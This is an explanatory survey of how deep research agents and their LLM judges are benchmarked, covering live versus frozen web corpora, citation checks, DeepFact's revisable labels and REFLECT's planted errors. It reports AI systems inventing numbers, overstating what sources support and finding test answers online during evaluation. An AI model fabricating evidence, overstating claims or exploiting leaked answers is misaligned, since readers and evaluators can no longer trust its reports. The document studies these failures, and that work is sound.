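The benchmark may especially favor this method, because its quality score comes from a judge that can't look anything up. The preference data also carried little information about factual errors, because the team removed reports with evident errors and kept the two best for each question before the experts saw them. The rubric writer therefore had little opportunity to learn to penalize factual errors, and a model trained on its rubrics could become much better at writing reports that people like without becoming any more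 accurate.

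## LiveResearchBench and DeepResearchGym: grading on the live web or on a frozen corpus

DR Tulu's training improved its results much less when another team tested it on a frozen corpus, a stored collection of documents, instead of the live web. Benchmark builders have to choose between the two. On the live web, systems can find the latest information, but the evidence and even the correct answers can change between tests. A frozen corpus gives every system the same pages each time, but those pages become outdated and can't answer questions about newer information.

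Suppose the legislature in the pay transparency example lowers the threshold from 250 staff to 100 on 1 June. On the live web, a system tested in May should answer 250 and one tested in July should answer 100. If the July system scores higher, it may be better, or it may have had clearer pages to read. On a corpus frozen in May, the right answer stays 250, so the two scores are comparable, but the test can't show whether either system would find the new law.

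### Live tasks with a fixed meaning

*LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) uses the live web. Its 100 tasks, which took over 1,500 hours of human work, cover subjects from health to business. Some contain a placeholder that the benchmark replaces with the date of the test. One of these asks for a report on the evolution of artistic styles from ancient civilizations to the test date.

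The tasks also specify details that a short question would leave open. For example, the report on art should be a formal academic one for undergraduates, and it should analyse the major artists, techniques and materials of each period. To find such gaps, the team had OpenAI's and Google's deep research systems produce clarifying questions about draft questions. Experts then wrote the answers into the tasks. This should reduce disagreement about what a good answer is, but not about how much each quality matters.

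Only some tasks depend on when they are run. One sample task compares music streaming services "as of now", but another covers the COVID-19 vaccine market from 2021 to 2025. That period has ended, so the second task no longer tests whether a system can keep up with events.

GPT-5 wrote a checklist for each task. One of the nine items for a question about the size of the American market for enterprise AI services in 2024 and 2025 is whether the report gives the market size for both years. Annotators marked each item as appropriate, inappropriate, valid but unnecessary, or needing changes. A second group reviewed their decisions, and a third resolved conflicts and edited the final version.

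That item doesn't state the figure it asks for, and neither do RACE's criteria, which let outdated reports pass in DREAM's test. The judge's instructions are to fail an item if the information is incorrect, but the judge receives only the question, the checklist and the report, so it can catch a wrong figure only from memory.

### A scoring format for each measure

Wang and colleagues first tried having a judge give each report a single rating. Even the best models agreed with people less than 60% of the time, because a judge that rated a report well overall rarely checked its details for errors. The team then chose a separate format for each of six measures. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both grade reports on the first five, and the benchmark combines their verdicts. The agreement figure for citation accuracy comes from the team's conference slides.

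| Measure | Format | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Ten yes-or-no questions, the same for every task | 98.3% |
| Coverage | The task's own checklist | 100.0% |
| Consistency | Starts at 100 and falls as the judge finds more contradictions | 82.0% |
| Citation association | Starts at 100 and falls as the judge finds more uncited claims | 85.9% |
| Depth of analysis | Comparison with a report by the Open Deep Research system | 92.5% |
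| Citation accuracy | An agent opens the cited links | 87.1% |

The highest agreement figures overstate how well a single model matches the expert. For presentation and coverage, an expert first answered each checklist question, then read the verdicts and reasons of three models and chose the ones they preferred. The reported agreement is the share of cases in which the expert preferred Gemini, GPT-5 or both. When these two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, as they did on 16% of presentation questions, one of them must match the expert's answer. Gemini alone reached 95% on presentation and GPT-5 alone 85%. Reading the models' reasons may also have changed the expert's mind.

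People checked 128 faults that the judges had reported for consistency and 128 for citation association, and confirmed 82% and 86% of them, respectively. Most of the reported faults are therefore real, but this check doesn't measure how many faults the judges missed.

None of the six measures establishes factual correctness, a surprising gap in a benchmark meant to test the use of current information. Even the consistency judge looks only for contradictions within the report and is instructed to ignore factual accuracy.

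### Citation errors

Seventeen systems were tested in 2025. LangChain's Open Deep Research, running on GPT-5, had the highest average across the four measures in the main table, at 73.7. GPT-5 with ordinary web search averaged 73.1. OpenAI's o3 deep research system covered 85% of the checklist items but scored only 30.9 for citation association because it left many important claims uncited.

Wang and colleagues checked the links of three leading systems on the two kinds of task that need the most searching. The agent groups the claims that cite the same page, so it opens each page only once. It then checks whether the link works, whether the page is on topic and whether it supports the claims. The table gives the average number of errors per report.

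| Task and system | Dead links | Off-topic links | Unsupported claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search: GPT-5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 19.2 |
| Wide search: Open Deep Research | 5.0 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 29.9 |
| Wide search: Grok-4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 33.4 | 47.0 |
| Market analysis: GPT-5 | 11.1 | 10.1 | 43.8 | 65.0 |
| Market analysis: Grok-4 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 61.5 | 74.2 |
| Market analysis: Open Deep Research | 11.9 | 11.6 | 68.4 | 91.9 |

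Unsupported claims are by far the most common error, so checking only that links work would miss most errors. But these are raw counts, and a report with more citations has more chances for error. Open Deep Research had the best citation association score of the three systems but also the most citation errors in market analysis. The counting rule is also strict, since every source attached to a claim has to support it. A claim with five irrelevant sources adds five errors.

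Systems from late 2026 still make this kind of mistake. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks such as comparing products and planning trips. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 did best, each passing 54.55% of the tasks. Among four high-scoring configurations, the most common research fault was a claim that its source only partly supported. For example, Opus 5.5 proposed a referral program for a bookstore's newsletter with rewards ranging from a public mention to store credit, but the cited page supported only the mention.

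### DeepResearchGym: a stored copy of the web

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with two large stored collections of web pages. ClueWeb22-B holds some of the most visited pages of 2022, including about 87 million in English. FineWeb's December 2024 snapshot has over 180 million pages, which are more recent but less even in quality. Researchers choose one collection for a test, and access is free.

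A system uses the collection through two commands. The search command takes a query and returns a ranked list of pages. A model converts the query and every page into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings, and the command returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. The same query will return the same list next year. The fetch command takes a page's address and returns its stored text. A judge can also use fetch to check a citation against the version that the system read, even if the live page has changed or disappeared.

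The test questions come from Researchy Questions, a set of about 96,000 real queries to Microsoft's Bing search engine after which people opened several pages. Ning and colleagues use 1,000 of those that led to the most clicks. A language model reads the pages that people clicked and lists their key points, and GPT-4.1 mini judges which of these points a report includes:

$$\text{key point recall}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}c_j$$

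Here $M$ is the number of key points, and $c_j$ is 1 if the report supports point $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. A report that supports 13 of 20 points scores 65%. A second measure gives the share of points that the report contradicts.

Clicks are easy to collect and show what people with a real question chose to read, and no expert has to write a rubric. But people click on a page because it looks useful in the search results, which doesn't make it accurate or complete. The key points are also as old as the pages they come from, so a report with newer facts can miss some of them or be marked as contradicting them.

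The benchmark also scores clarity, insight and citations. Its "citation recall" is the share of claims that have a citation, whether or not the source supports them. The term usually means a stricter measure, so these figures can't be compared with citation recall reported elsewhere.

### The same systems with frozen and commercial search

Ning and colleagues tested whether the stored web gives realistic results by running five open systems twice, once with each system's usual commercial search service and once with ClueWeb22-B. Search-o1 and Search-R1 write short answers and served as a low baseline. The table omits citation scores for its last three systems because they cite almost nothing.

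| System | Key points, commercial | Key points, frozen | Citation precision, commercial | Citation precision, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 | 89.1 | 85.4 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 | 85.9 | 81.3 |
| HuggingFace DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 | – | – |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 | – | – |
| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | – | – |

Only OpenDeepSearch and HuggingFace DeepSearch swap places in the ranking, and their scores were nearly tied when they used commercial search. This is weaker support for frozen search than it seems, because the systems differ so much in quality that GPT-Researcher would rank first and Search-R1 last with almost any reasonable search tool.

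Four of the five systems covered more key points on the frozen corpus, but this doesn't show that its search is better. The key points come from pages that people clicked, and the click records refer to ClueWeb22, so the frozen corpus contains many of those pages. A commercial service may return newer or different ones.

Scores on individual questions varied more between the two search tools than the averages did. For the stronger systems, questions with high coverage under one tool tended to have high coverage under the other. Citation scores on the same question were almost unrelated across the tools, because a system that finds different pages makes different claims and cites different sources. Ning and colleagues reasonably conclude that a benchmark should give every system it compares the same search tool.

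Seven of the paper's authors also compared pairs of reports without knowing which systems had written them. The LLM judge agreed with them well, with a kappa of 0.72 for key points and 0.84 to 0.89 for the other measures. The seven agreed with each other at 0.87, far better than the experts who compared reports for ScholarQA-CS2. But the authors couldn't declare ties, they knew what the benchmark was meant to reward, and many of their choices were probably easy if the pairs included the weaker systems.

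Such a comparison can't include closed products, because outsiders can't replace their search tools. Perplexity's deep research system covered 72.5% of the key points, more than any other system, but it used its own search tool.

### Smaller frozen collections

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how much the search tool matters. It pairs 830 hard short-answer questions with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents, in which people confirmed the evidence for every answer. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25, an older method that matches words, and 70.1% with a modern search model on the same documents. With Google's search service, it answered 59.9% correctly.

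The model was the same each time, so most of the 14-point gain on the fixed corpus must come from the search tool. A gap that large between two companies' systems on the live web could come entirely from their search tools. The fixed corpus is artificial, though, because Chen and colleagues collected its documents for these questions. Their test also grades short answers, so it doesn't show how much a better search tool would improve a long report.

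Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) tried to keep more of the web's clutter in *Deep Research Bench*, a benchmark from the company FutureSearch that is unrelated to the similarly named DeepResearch Bench. Its 89 original tasks involve finding such things as a number, a dataset or the original source of a claim, and people worked out the answers. A program collected thousands of pages in advance for each task, and over 100,000 for some.

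When an agent searches, the program sends the query to Google's live index, removes any result it has no stored copy of, and writes a new summary of each remaining page from the stored text. The stored pages don't change, but the same query can return a different list next year if Google changes its ranking.

Eleven models took this test with both live and frozen pages. Nine scored lower with frozen pages, and the average fell by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o3 dropped from 0.51 to 0.46, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 0.45 to 0.46 and moved from fourth place to a tie for first. The models in the strong and weak groups stayed much the same, but the frozen version can't show which of two models with similar scores is better, especially with only two runs per model.

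Bosse and colleagues point out that any stored collection tends to make the task easier, because its makers can include the pages that lead to the right answer but can't predict all the bad pages that might mislead an agent. Newer models may also have learned about later events in training, which freezing the pages doesn't prevent. FutureSearch expects to make new snapshots from time to time. It has since expanded the set to 169 tasks, and the best score in June 2026 was 0.553, compared with 0.452 for o3 on the same leaderboard.

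A frozen corpus can also keep the answers to the test out of reach. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for cases where an agent found the test question and its answer online. Alibaba's Tongyi system found the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one older medical exam set. Across six benchmarks, they estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4%. Those tests have short answers, but a system writing a long report could benefit similarly if it found the rubric. The LiveResearchBench and ResearchRubrics datasets are both on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing data and models.

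### Renewing the questions

Replacing a benchmark's tasks can also keep it current. *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) automatically takes its tasks from recent papers on the preprint server arXiv. For each paper, a system has to find and synthesize the related research. Because the papers are new, models are less likely to have seen them in training. No system in the original test had a geometric mean above 31% across measures of retrieval, synthesis and support for claims. A low score lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, so scores of 90, 90 and 10 have an average of 63 but a geometric mean of 43.

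*DR-Arena*, presented at ACL in July 2026, goes further by building its questions from live pages. In the version Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe, an examiner running on Gemini 3 Pro picks a topic from Google Trends and finds a page with many useful links. It downloads that page and the pages it links to, and arranges them in a tree. A chain of links provides a question that takes several steps, and neighbouring pages provide items to compare.

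One question describes a handheld games console from 1989 by its designer's earlier work, and the agents must identify the console and compare its battery life with that of its competitors. The examiner writes the question and its rubric together, from pages it has just downloaded. Two agents then answer. If both do well, the next question is harder in both respects. If one loses because it left out details, the next question demands more details. The match ends when one agent wins clearly or builds a large enough lead, or when the match reaches its limit on rounds.

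Gao and colleagues compared DR-Arena's ranking of six models with that of Search Arena, a leaderboard based on people's blind votes between answers. The rank correlation was 0.94. The rankings differed only in the last two places, where DR-Arena put Perplexity fifth and Claude Opus 4.1 sixth, and voters did the reverse. Gao and colleagues suggest that the examiner marked Claude down for invented numbers, which voters overlooked because Claude wrote better.

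The result is encouraging, but the human ratings of some models were very close. In Search Arena, only 17 rating points separated second place from sixth, so the second-place model would be expected to win about 52% of its matches against the sixth. DR-Arena spread the same five models over 133 points. Because the human ratings were so close, the exact match in the order of these models could be partly luck.

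The same comparison gives a correlation of −0.63 for LiveResearchBench and −0.90 for FutureSearch's benchmark. These figures don't show that the benchmarks rank systems backwards. The first comes from only four models. FutureSearch's benchmark mostly grades answers against ones that people worked out in advance, and a model can be better at finding a correct number without writing the answer that voters prefer.

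New questions make scores from different dates hard to compare, just as changing criteria do. To measure progress, developers have to run the old system again on the new questions, which they can't do once its owner withdraws it.

### How much the evidence drifts

Huang and colleagues measured how quickly changes on the web affect scores. EverydayBench sets its success criteria in advance but not the answers, and a judge compares an agent's claims with the live versions of the pages the agent cites. The team kept one set of outputs for all 77 tasks and graded it three times.

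| When the judge graded the outputs | Average score |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The same outputs scored 7.6 points lower after a month. Variation in the judge doesn't explain the drop, because five gradings of another fixed set of outputs, without such delays, stayed within 0.8 points of each other. Prices, review counts and available dates had changed on the cited pages. Some pages may also have stopped loading, which counts as a lack of verification rather than an error. Many EverydayBench tasks involve shopping or travel, so research reports on subjects that change more slowly would probably lose less.

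The drop is reasonable if the score is meant to measure whether someone could still act on the answer. It is unfair if one system's outputs are graded a month after they were produced and another's are graded sooner. A benchmark can avoid the problem by grading all systems at once or by saving each cited page when the system reads it.

Rankings were more stable in a different experiment, in which the team ran three agents again 30 days later and graded the new outputs promptly. Scores showed no general decline, and the three agents' averages stayed in the same order. On single tasks, 299 of 342 comparisons between agents (87.4%) kept the same order. Some of the other 43 may reflect chance differences between runs rather than changes on the web. The experiment doesn't show whether delayed grading of old outputs would change a ranking.

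In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) looked at a longer period. They took 203 questions about LangChain, a software toolkit, and searched ten collections of code and documentation as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, LangChain's main collection shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and its share of the useful documents fell from 51% to 25%. The 2025 versions of the ten collections still supported all but one of the 640 key facts needed to answer the questions, because related projects covered much of the same material.

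They then tested 14 search models on both snapshots. One measure, which rewards a search model for ranking useful and varied documents near the top, fell by about 0.02 on average, and for the best model of 2024 it fell from 0.503 to 0.480. The 14 models form 91 pairs, so the rank correlations can be converted into the number of pairs whose order reversed.

| What the measure rewards | Rank correlation | Reversed pairs out of 91 |
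|---|---|---|
| Finding many of the useful documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| Ranking useful, varied documents in the top 10 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Covering all the key facts in the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

The ranking changed most on coverage of key facts, the measure closest to what a research report needs. The test stayed usable only because Kuissi and colleagues had a model judge the documents again for 2025. A search model that found the right page in its new location would have received no credit under the 2024 list of useful documents.

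The key facts stayed the same, and they came from answers written before the 2025 snapshot. A 2025 document can support an old fact that is no longer good advice, for example because the software now has a better method. Fixing this requires revising the facts as well as searching newer pages, which is why DeepFact keeps versions of its factual labels.

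## DeepFact: factual labels that can be challenged and revised

Experts comparing whole reports often disagree about which is better, as they did in the ScholarQA-CS2 study. A benchmark for fact-checkers needs reliable answers about single claims, and *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether experts can supply them. Specialists working alone correctly labelled only 60.8% of a hidden set of claims whose answers the researchers knew. The team, from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, then built a benchmark whose labels can change when someone presents better evidence.

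### Testing the experts

The experts were doctoral students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The team preferred students to professors, who had often missed fine details in trial runs. Each expert wrote six research questions in a field where they had published as first author. For each expert, three deep research systems, from OpenAI, Google and an open-source project, wrote two reports each. The expert then picked the report from each system that they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which suggests there were five experts.

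The experts labelled about 40 sentences per report. The researchers favored sentences that mattered most to the report's argument or that an automatic checker had flagged as doubtful. Nearly a quarter of the items were hidden test claims, most of them real sentences that the researchers had altered to make them false. One alteration swapped the 2025 and 2012 studies credited with two findings about how antibiotic resistance spreads. Another changed persistence from one of the factors associated with language learners' listening scores to the main factor. The true test claims were narrow, such as a single statistic, and a model and then a person had checked them against the cited source.

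The researchers don't need to be specialists to use this method, since they only have to confirm that their change introduced an error. When the experts later saw the test claims and how the team had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that they had to pass them to get full pay. The labelling took over 400 hours, including later rounds and a separate set of computer science reports that the team labelled itself. The average was about 25 minutes per claim, or roughly 17 minutes in the first round if the time was divided in the same way for both sets. Huang and colleagues say a hard claim can take hours.

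The experts were confident in their answers and often didn't notice their mistakes. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reports, the need to combine evidence from several papers, and the narrowness of expertise. In a pilot, someone who specialized in training language models by reinforcement learning was slower and less accurate on a report about retrieval-augmented generation. Attention also declined over long sessions. These explanations are plausible, but they come from observing the pilot, not from an experiment that varied each factor.

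Adding a second expert may not help much. In the pilot, annotators from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first expert, which raised agreement without necessarily making the labels more accurate.

### What the 60.8% measures

The hidden set has 143 claims, of which 120 are planted errors and 23 are true. The experts got 87 right. Someone who rejected every claim would have got 120 right, or 84%.

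The experts, who were checking reports in their own fields, made 56 mistakes. If any label other than "supported" counts as catching a planted error, at most 23 of these mistakes were true claims wrongly rejected, and at least 33 were planted errors accepted. The experts therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the planted errors.

The 39% error rate may not apply to experts' labels on ordinary claims, because most ordinary claims are true. Among the test set's claims without planted errors, 27% are unsupported. If the experts rarely rejected true claims and missed nearly half of the false ones, about 87% of their labels on these claims would be right. The actual share depends on how often they reject true claims, and 23 examples are too few to estimate that rate well.

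### Audit, then score

Huang and colleagues call their alternative Audit-then-Score. Each entry in the benchmark contains a sentence, the full report it came from, a label and a written reason for it. A claim is "supported" if the literature backs every part of it and no equally credible source disagrees. It is "contradictory" if a reliable source refutes any part, and "inconclusive" if the evidence is missing, weak or mixed.

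A verifier, a system that checks claims, labels every sentence. Wherever it disagrees with the benchmark, it must submit its own label with evidence and a reason. An auditor, either a human expert or another model, compares this case with the benchmark's recorded reason and accepts the change only if the new case is stronger. The verifier is scored only after the accepted changes have produced a new version of the benchmark. An ordinary benchmark would count every disagreement as the verifier's mistake.

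Suppose a report claims that method A is better than method B, and the claim starts with the label "inconclusive". If a verifier finds a study in which B scored higher and the auditor accepts this evidence, the label changes to "contradictory". If another verifier later presents a newer and stronger study that favors A, the label can change to "supported".

Some challenges to a label should fail. In one real example, a sentence says that researchers have proposed training reward models, which predict human preferences, specifically for long texts. The team's verifier labeled it "supported" because the cited paper describes another team's work in those terms. The human label is "contradictory" because that other team used existing language models as judges and didn't train a reward model. The verifier relied on the cited paper's secondhand description, while the reason given for the human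 label refers to the original work.

### What each round added

After labelling the claims alone, the experts audited three verifiers in turn. The team told the experts that both they and the verifiers made mistakes, but not how good each verifier was. The verifiers included SmolAgents, an existing open-source agent, and DeepFact-Eval, the team's own verifier.

| Round | Verifier | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Hidden claims right |
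|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | – | 621 | 65.5% | 87 (60.8%) |
| Audit 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 115 (80.4%) |
| Audit 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 122 (85.3%) |
| Audit 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 130 (90.9%) |

The first audit brought most of the improvement. SmolAgents alone was right on 104 of the hidden claims, or 73%, so the experts and the agent together did better than either alone. The two disagreed on 63 claims, and the experts clearly weren't just copying the agent. They correctly changed their answer on 32 claims and correctly kept it on 19. On 8 they kept a wrong answer when the agent was right, and on 4 they gave up a correct answer for the agent's wrong one.

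*Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an Amazon Science account by members of the team, offers a simple explanation. An expert working alone has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor compares two cases that are already written.

The study doesn't show how much of the gain comes from that comparison. No control group rechecked the same claims without an agent, and a second look alone might have caught some errors. Also, most of the hidden claims are false, so anything that made the experts more suspicious would have raised their score.

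Auditing every dispute may not be necessary. When the team replayed the process with a random three-quarters of the disputes, accuracy still reached 89.5%, but with a quarter it was 76.2%. Requiring a second, automated auditor to approve each change made little difference, with a final accuracy of 90.2%.

### The benchmark and its verifier

The resulting benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has 944 claims from 20 reports. The development set consists of 323 claims from five computer science reports, which the team labeled itself. The other 621 claims, including the hidden ones, form the test set. Because the team oversampled doubtful sentences, the 27% share of unsupported claims isn't an estimate of how often research systems get things wrong.

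DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report to understand what a sentence means in context. It writes up to five Google queries, has a smaller model summarize the retrieved documents, and then uses follow-up questions to find details in each document that the summary left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more before giving a label and a reason.

Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 83.4% on the frozen release, 14.3 points above the best earlier deep research system and 24.9 points above the best traditional fact-checker. For this comparison, they merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported". All the systems in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

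| Verifier | Accuracy | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten related claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | $0.62 |
| FIRE, the best traditional fact-checker | 58.5% | negligible |

About 59% of the test claims are supported, so a program that accepted every claim would match FIRE. Traditional fact-checkers split a sentence into small facts and look for a search snippet that confirms each one. They tend to reject a claim when they find none, even if the evidence is spread across a paper. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two annotators checked one of these programs, VeriScore, on simpler claims. Where they agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but 65% of its "unsupported" ones.

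GPT-Researcher has the opposite weakness. Its published scores imply that it catches only about a quarter of the unsupported claims, while DeepFact-Eval catches roughly three-quarters. But DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 per claim, so checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350, or $63 if the claims were checked in groups of ten.

A single label also can't show how badly a claim misstates the evidence. One sentence in DeepFact-Bench is labeled contradictory only because it lists a set of one-step questions among several sets of multi-step questions. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses a scale from 1 to 5 for how far a report's conclusions go beyond the documents it cites. Conclusions that score 3 or more are materially overstated. Across four sets of questions, these made up 25% to 27% of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol,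 45% to 54% from Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% from Gemini Deep Research. Many of them have some support in the cited pages, so a check for any supporting passage would accept them. DeepFact's definition of "supported" is strict enough to exclude some claims of this kind. For example, a sentence calling reinforcement learning the most promising approach to a scheduling problem is labeled inconclusive because recent reviews show no such consensus.

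### Drift toward the challenger

DeepFact-Eval helped set the labels it is scored against. It was the challenger in the last two audits, and whenever an expert accepted its challenge, the label was changed to match its verdict. GPT-Researcher and the traditional fact-checkers were never used to challenge labels. Huang and colleagues skipped that step because none of these rivals beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims, but this departs from their own rule that disputes come before scoring.

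Still, this probably doesn't explain DeepFact-Eval's lead. The answers to the hidden claims don't change during the audits, and no rival did better on them. SmolAgents had also been a challenger but scored only 68.8%. The size of the lead remains uncertain. Auditing GPT-Researcher's disagreements in the same way and rescoring both systems would help settle it.

Older datasets offer another check, since DeepFact-Eval had no part in their labels. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with abstracts, it agreed with the labels on 84.6% of 188 claims. In 12 of the 29 disagreements, the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer, but the abstract reports only that there was no convincing link with common variants of the gene. Experts could resolve 10 of the other 17, and they sided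 with DeepFact-Eval in 4. On ExpertQA, a set of answers that experts had labelled, DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of 200 labels. When experts reviewed 30 of these without seeing either verdict, they sided with DeepFact-Eval on 28.

These reviews support the claim that fixed expert labels contain many errors. But they covered only cases where the verifier disagreed with the original label, so they could raise the verifier's estimated accuracy but never lower it. They missed any case where both were wrong in the same way.

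Audit-then-Score can also miss errors that the experts and the verifier share. In the first audit, the experts and SmolAgents were both wrong on 16 of the 28 hidden claims that remained wrong afterwards. A later verifier can expose such an error only if it doesn't make the same one. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) warns that, in benchmark checks generally, the published numbers look the same whether an audit found no problem or checked the wrong things.

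### Who audits the auditor

An auditor who accepts challenges too easily would make the labels worse. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged the original answer to a cybersecurity test question whenever at least half of the models agreed on a different one. A model with search then checked about 1,000 of the flagged answers and found 23.8% wrong and 65.4% right. People reviewed 50 of its decisions and confirmed 46. At least on those tests, even a challenge that many models agreed on was therefore more often wrong than right.

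Experts are too expensive to audit every future challenge, so Huang and colleagues plan to have models do most of the auditing. In their test, one model audited another by comparing the other's verdicts with its own earlier ones. The resulting verdicts were more accurate on the hidden claims than the audited model's own, whether the stronger model audited the weaker one or the reverse. But Elasky and Nakasako found that on coding and reasoning tasks, weaker AI judges were not meaningfully more accurate when given arguments for two opposing sides instead of one. Those judges weren't assessing research papers, so the result doesn't refute the plan, but it is a reason to keep testing model auditors against known answers.

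Under the plan's safeguards, a verifier can trigger an audit only if it does better than the current labels on the hidden claims, and experts recheck the benchmark once revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which corrects a test of which meaning a word has in a sentence, is stricter because it allows models to flag doubtful labels but only people to set them.

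Hidden claims become less effective as a safeguard once they are revealed. The experts have now seen which claims were tests, so testing them again would require new hidden claims. The team also intends to release the claims as part of a test set, and a developer could train a verifier to pass them.

### Comparing scores across versions

A score on a changing benchmark means little unless readers know which version was used. Huang and colleagues therefore publish a log of accepted changes and ask developers to state their version. Developers can compare systems over time by testing them all on one frozen version or by rescoring old verdicts against newer labels.

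Rescoring is fair when the old label was wrong, but less fair when the evidence has changed. SciFact labels as true the claim that medication for attention deficit disorder does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, which fits a 2011 study. The reviewers changed the label to false after a 2024 study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. A verifier that accepted the claim in 2012 would now lose a point, although the newer study did not exist then. If the label were frozen, a verifier that found the 2024 study would lose the point instead. Recording whether each revision corrects a mistake or reflects new evidence would let developers treat the two kinds of revision differently. This revision is itself debatable, because the newer finding covers a wider range of conditions than the serious events in the claim.

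Benchmarks that are supposed to be fixed also get revised. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, which soon needed a corrected edition, HLE-Verified. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that this edition separates verified, revised and uncertain questions. The same paper cites an audit of database questions where corrections could change the ranking of methods.

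Close rankings on DeepFact-Bench are unreliable for the same reason. About a month after the last audit, the experts relabelled the ordinary claims with access to all the verifiers' reasons, and their new verdicts matched the old ones 92.7% of the time. DeepFact-Eval scores 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. This 1.9-point gap is much smaller than the 7.3% of labels that the experts changed.

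## REFLECT: testing graders with planted errors

The DeepFact study tested human experts by planting false claims among real ones. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) test LLM judges in a similar way. They plant one error in a copy of a research report, or of the record of a research run, and check whether a judge scores the original higher. Unlike a comparison with human preferences, this shows which kinds of error a judge misses.

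DREAM also planted flaws, but used them to compare two benchmarks. REFLECT, from Yale and IBM Research, tested 14 language models as judges and several ways of using them.

### One error per copy

The research runs come from DR Tulu and Alibaba's Tongyi system. They record each step a system took, including its reasoning, searches and search results. The reports come from DR Tulu and DeepResearch Bench.

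| Where the error is | Cases | Kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | Repeating an earlier search, summarizing results without adjusting the plan, leaving out evidence, inventing evidence |
| Tool use | 132 | Choosing the wrong tool, dropping a constraint, corrupting a search term, irrelevant results, citing the wrong source, stating facts that no source contains |
| Final report | 200 | Incomplete coverage, drifting off topic, wrong citations, missing evidence, fabrication, poor expression, incoherence |

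The researchers first confirm that the chosen passage doesn't already have the error they want to plant. A language model then rewrites that passage to add the error and leaves the rest unchanged. Any other errors in the original are also in the copy, so they shouldn't affect which version scores higher.

One report advises on routing delivery vehicles through congested traffic. When congestion is predictable and the fleet doesn't cause it, the report recommends travel times that vary with the time of day. When the fleet's own routes affect the traffic, it recommends a model in which travel times depend on traffic flow. The altered copy swaps the two recommendations, so its advice is wrong, but it reads just as well. A judge scores each version separately, without knowing that anything has changed, and passes if it scores the original higher.

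Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing checked every pair. They confirmed that the copy had the intended error, that the original didn't, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the annotators agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. For example, if each annotator accepted 90% of the pairs, they would agree on 82% by chance, and a kappa of 0.86 would mean they agreed on about 97%.

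This supports the labels, but it doesn't measure how well people would do the judges' task, because the annotators saw both versions side by side, with the changes highlighted and the error named. We don't know how many of these errors a person would catch in an unmarked report.

Some of the edits are also clumsy. In one of the paper's examples, the editing model inserted an invented statistic in the middle of the phrase "U.S. federal taxes", apparently treating the full stop in "U.S." as the end of a sentence. A judge could mark that version down for garbled text without noticing that the statistic is false.

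### Low scores and ties

In the main test, a judge reads the whole run or report and scores it on a few general qualities, such as coherence and agreement with the evidence. The final score is the average of these scores. The table covers half of the judges and gives the percentage of pairs in which the original scored higher.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
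| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |

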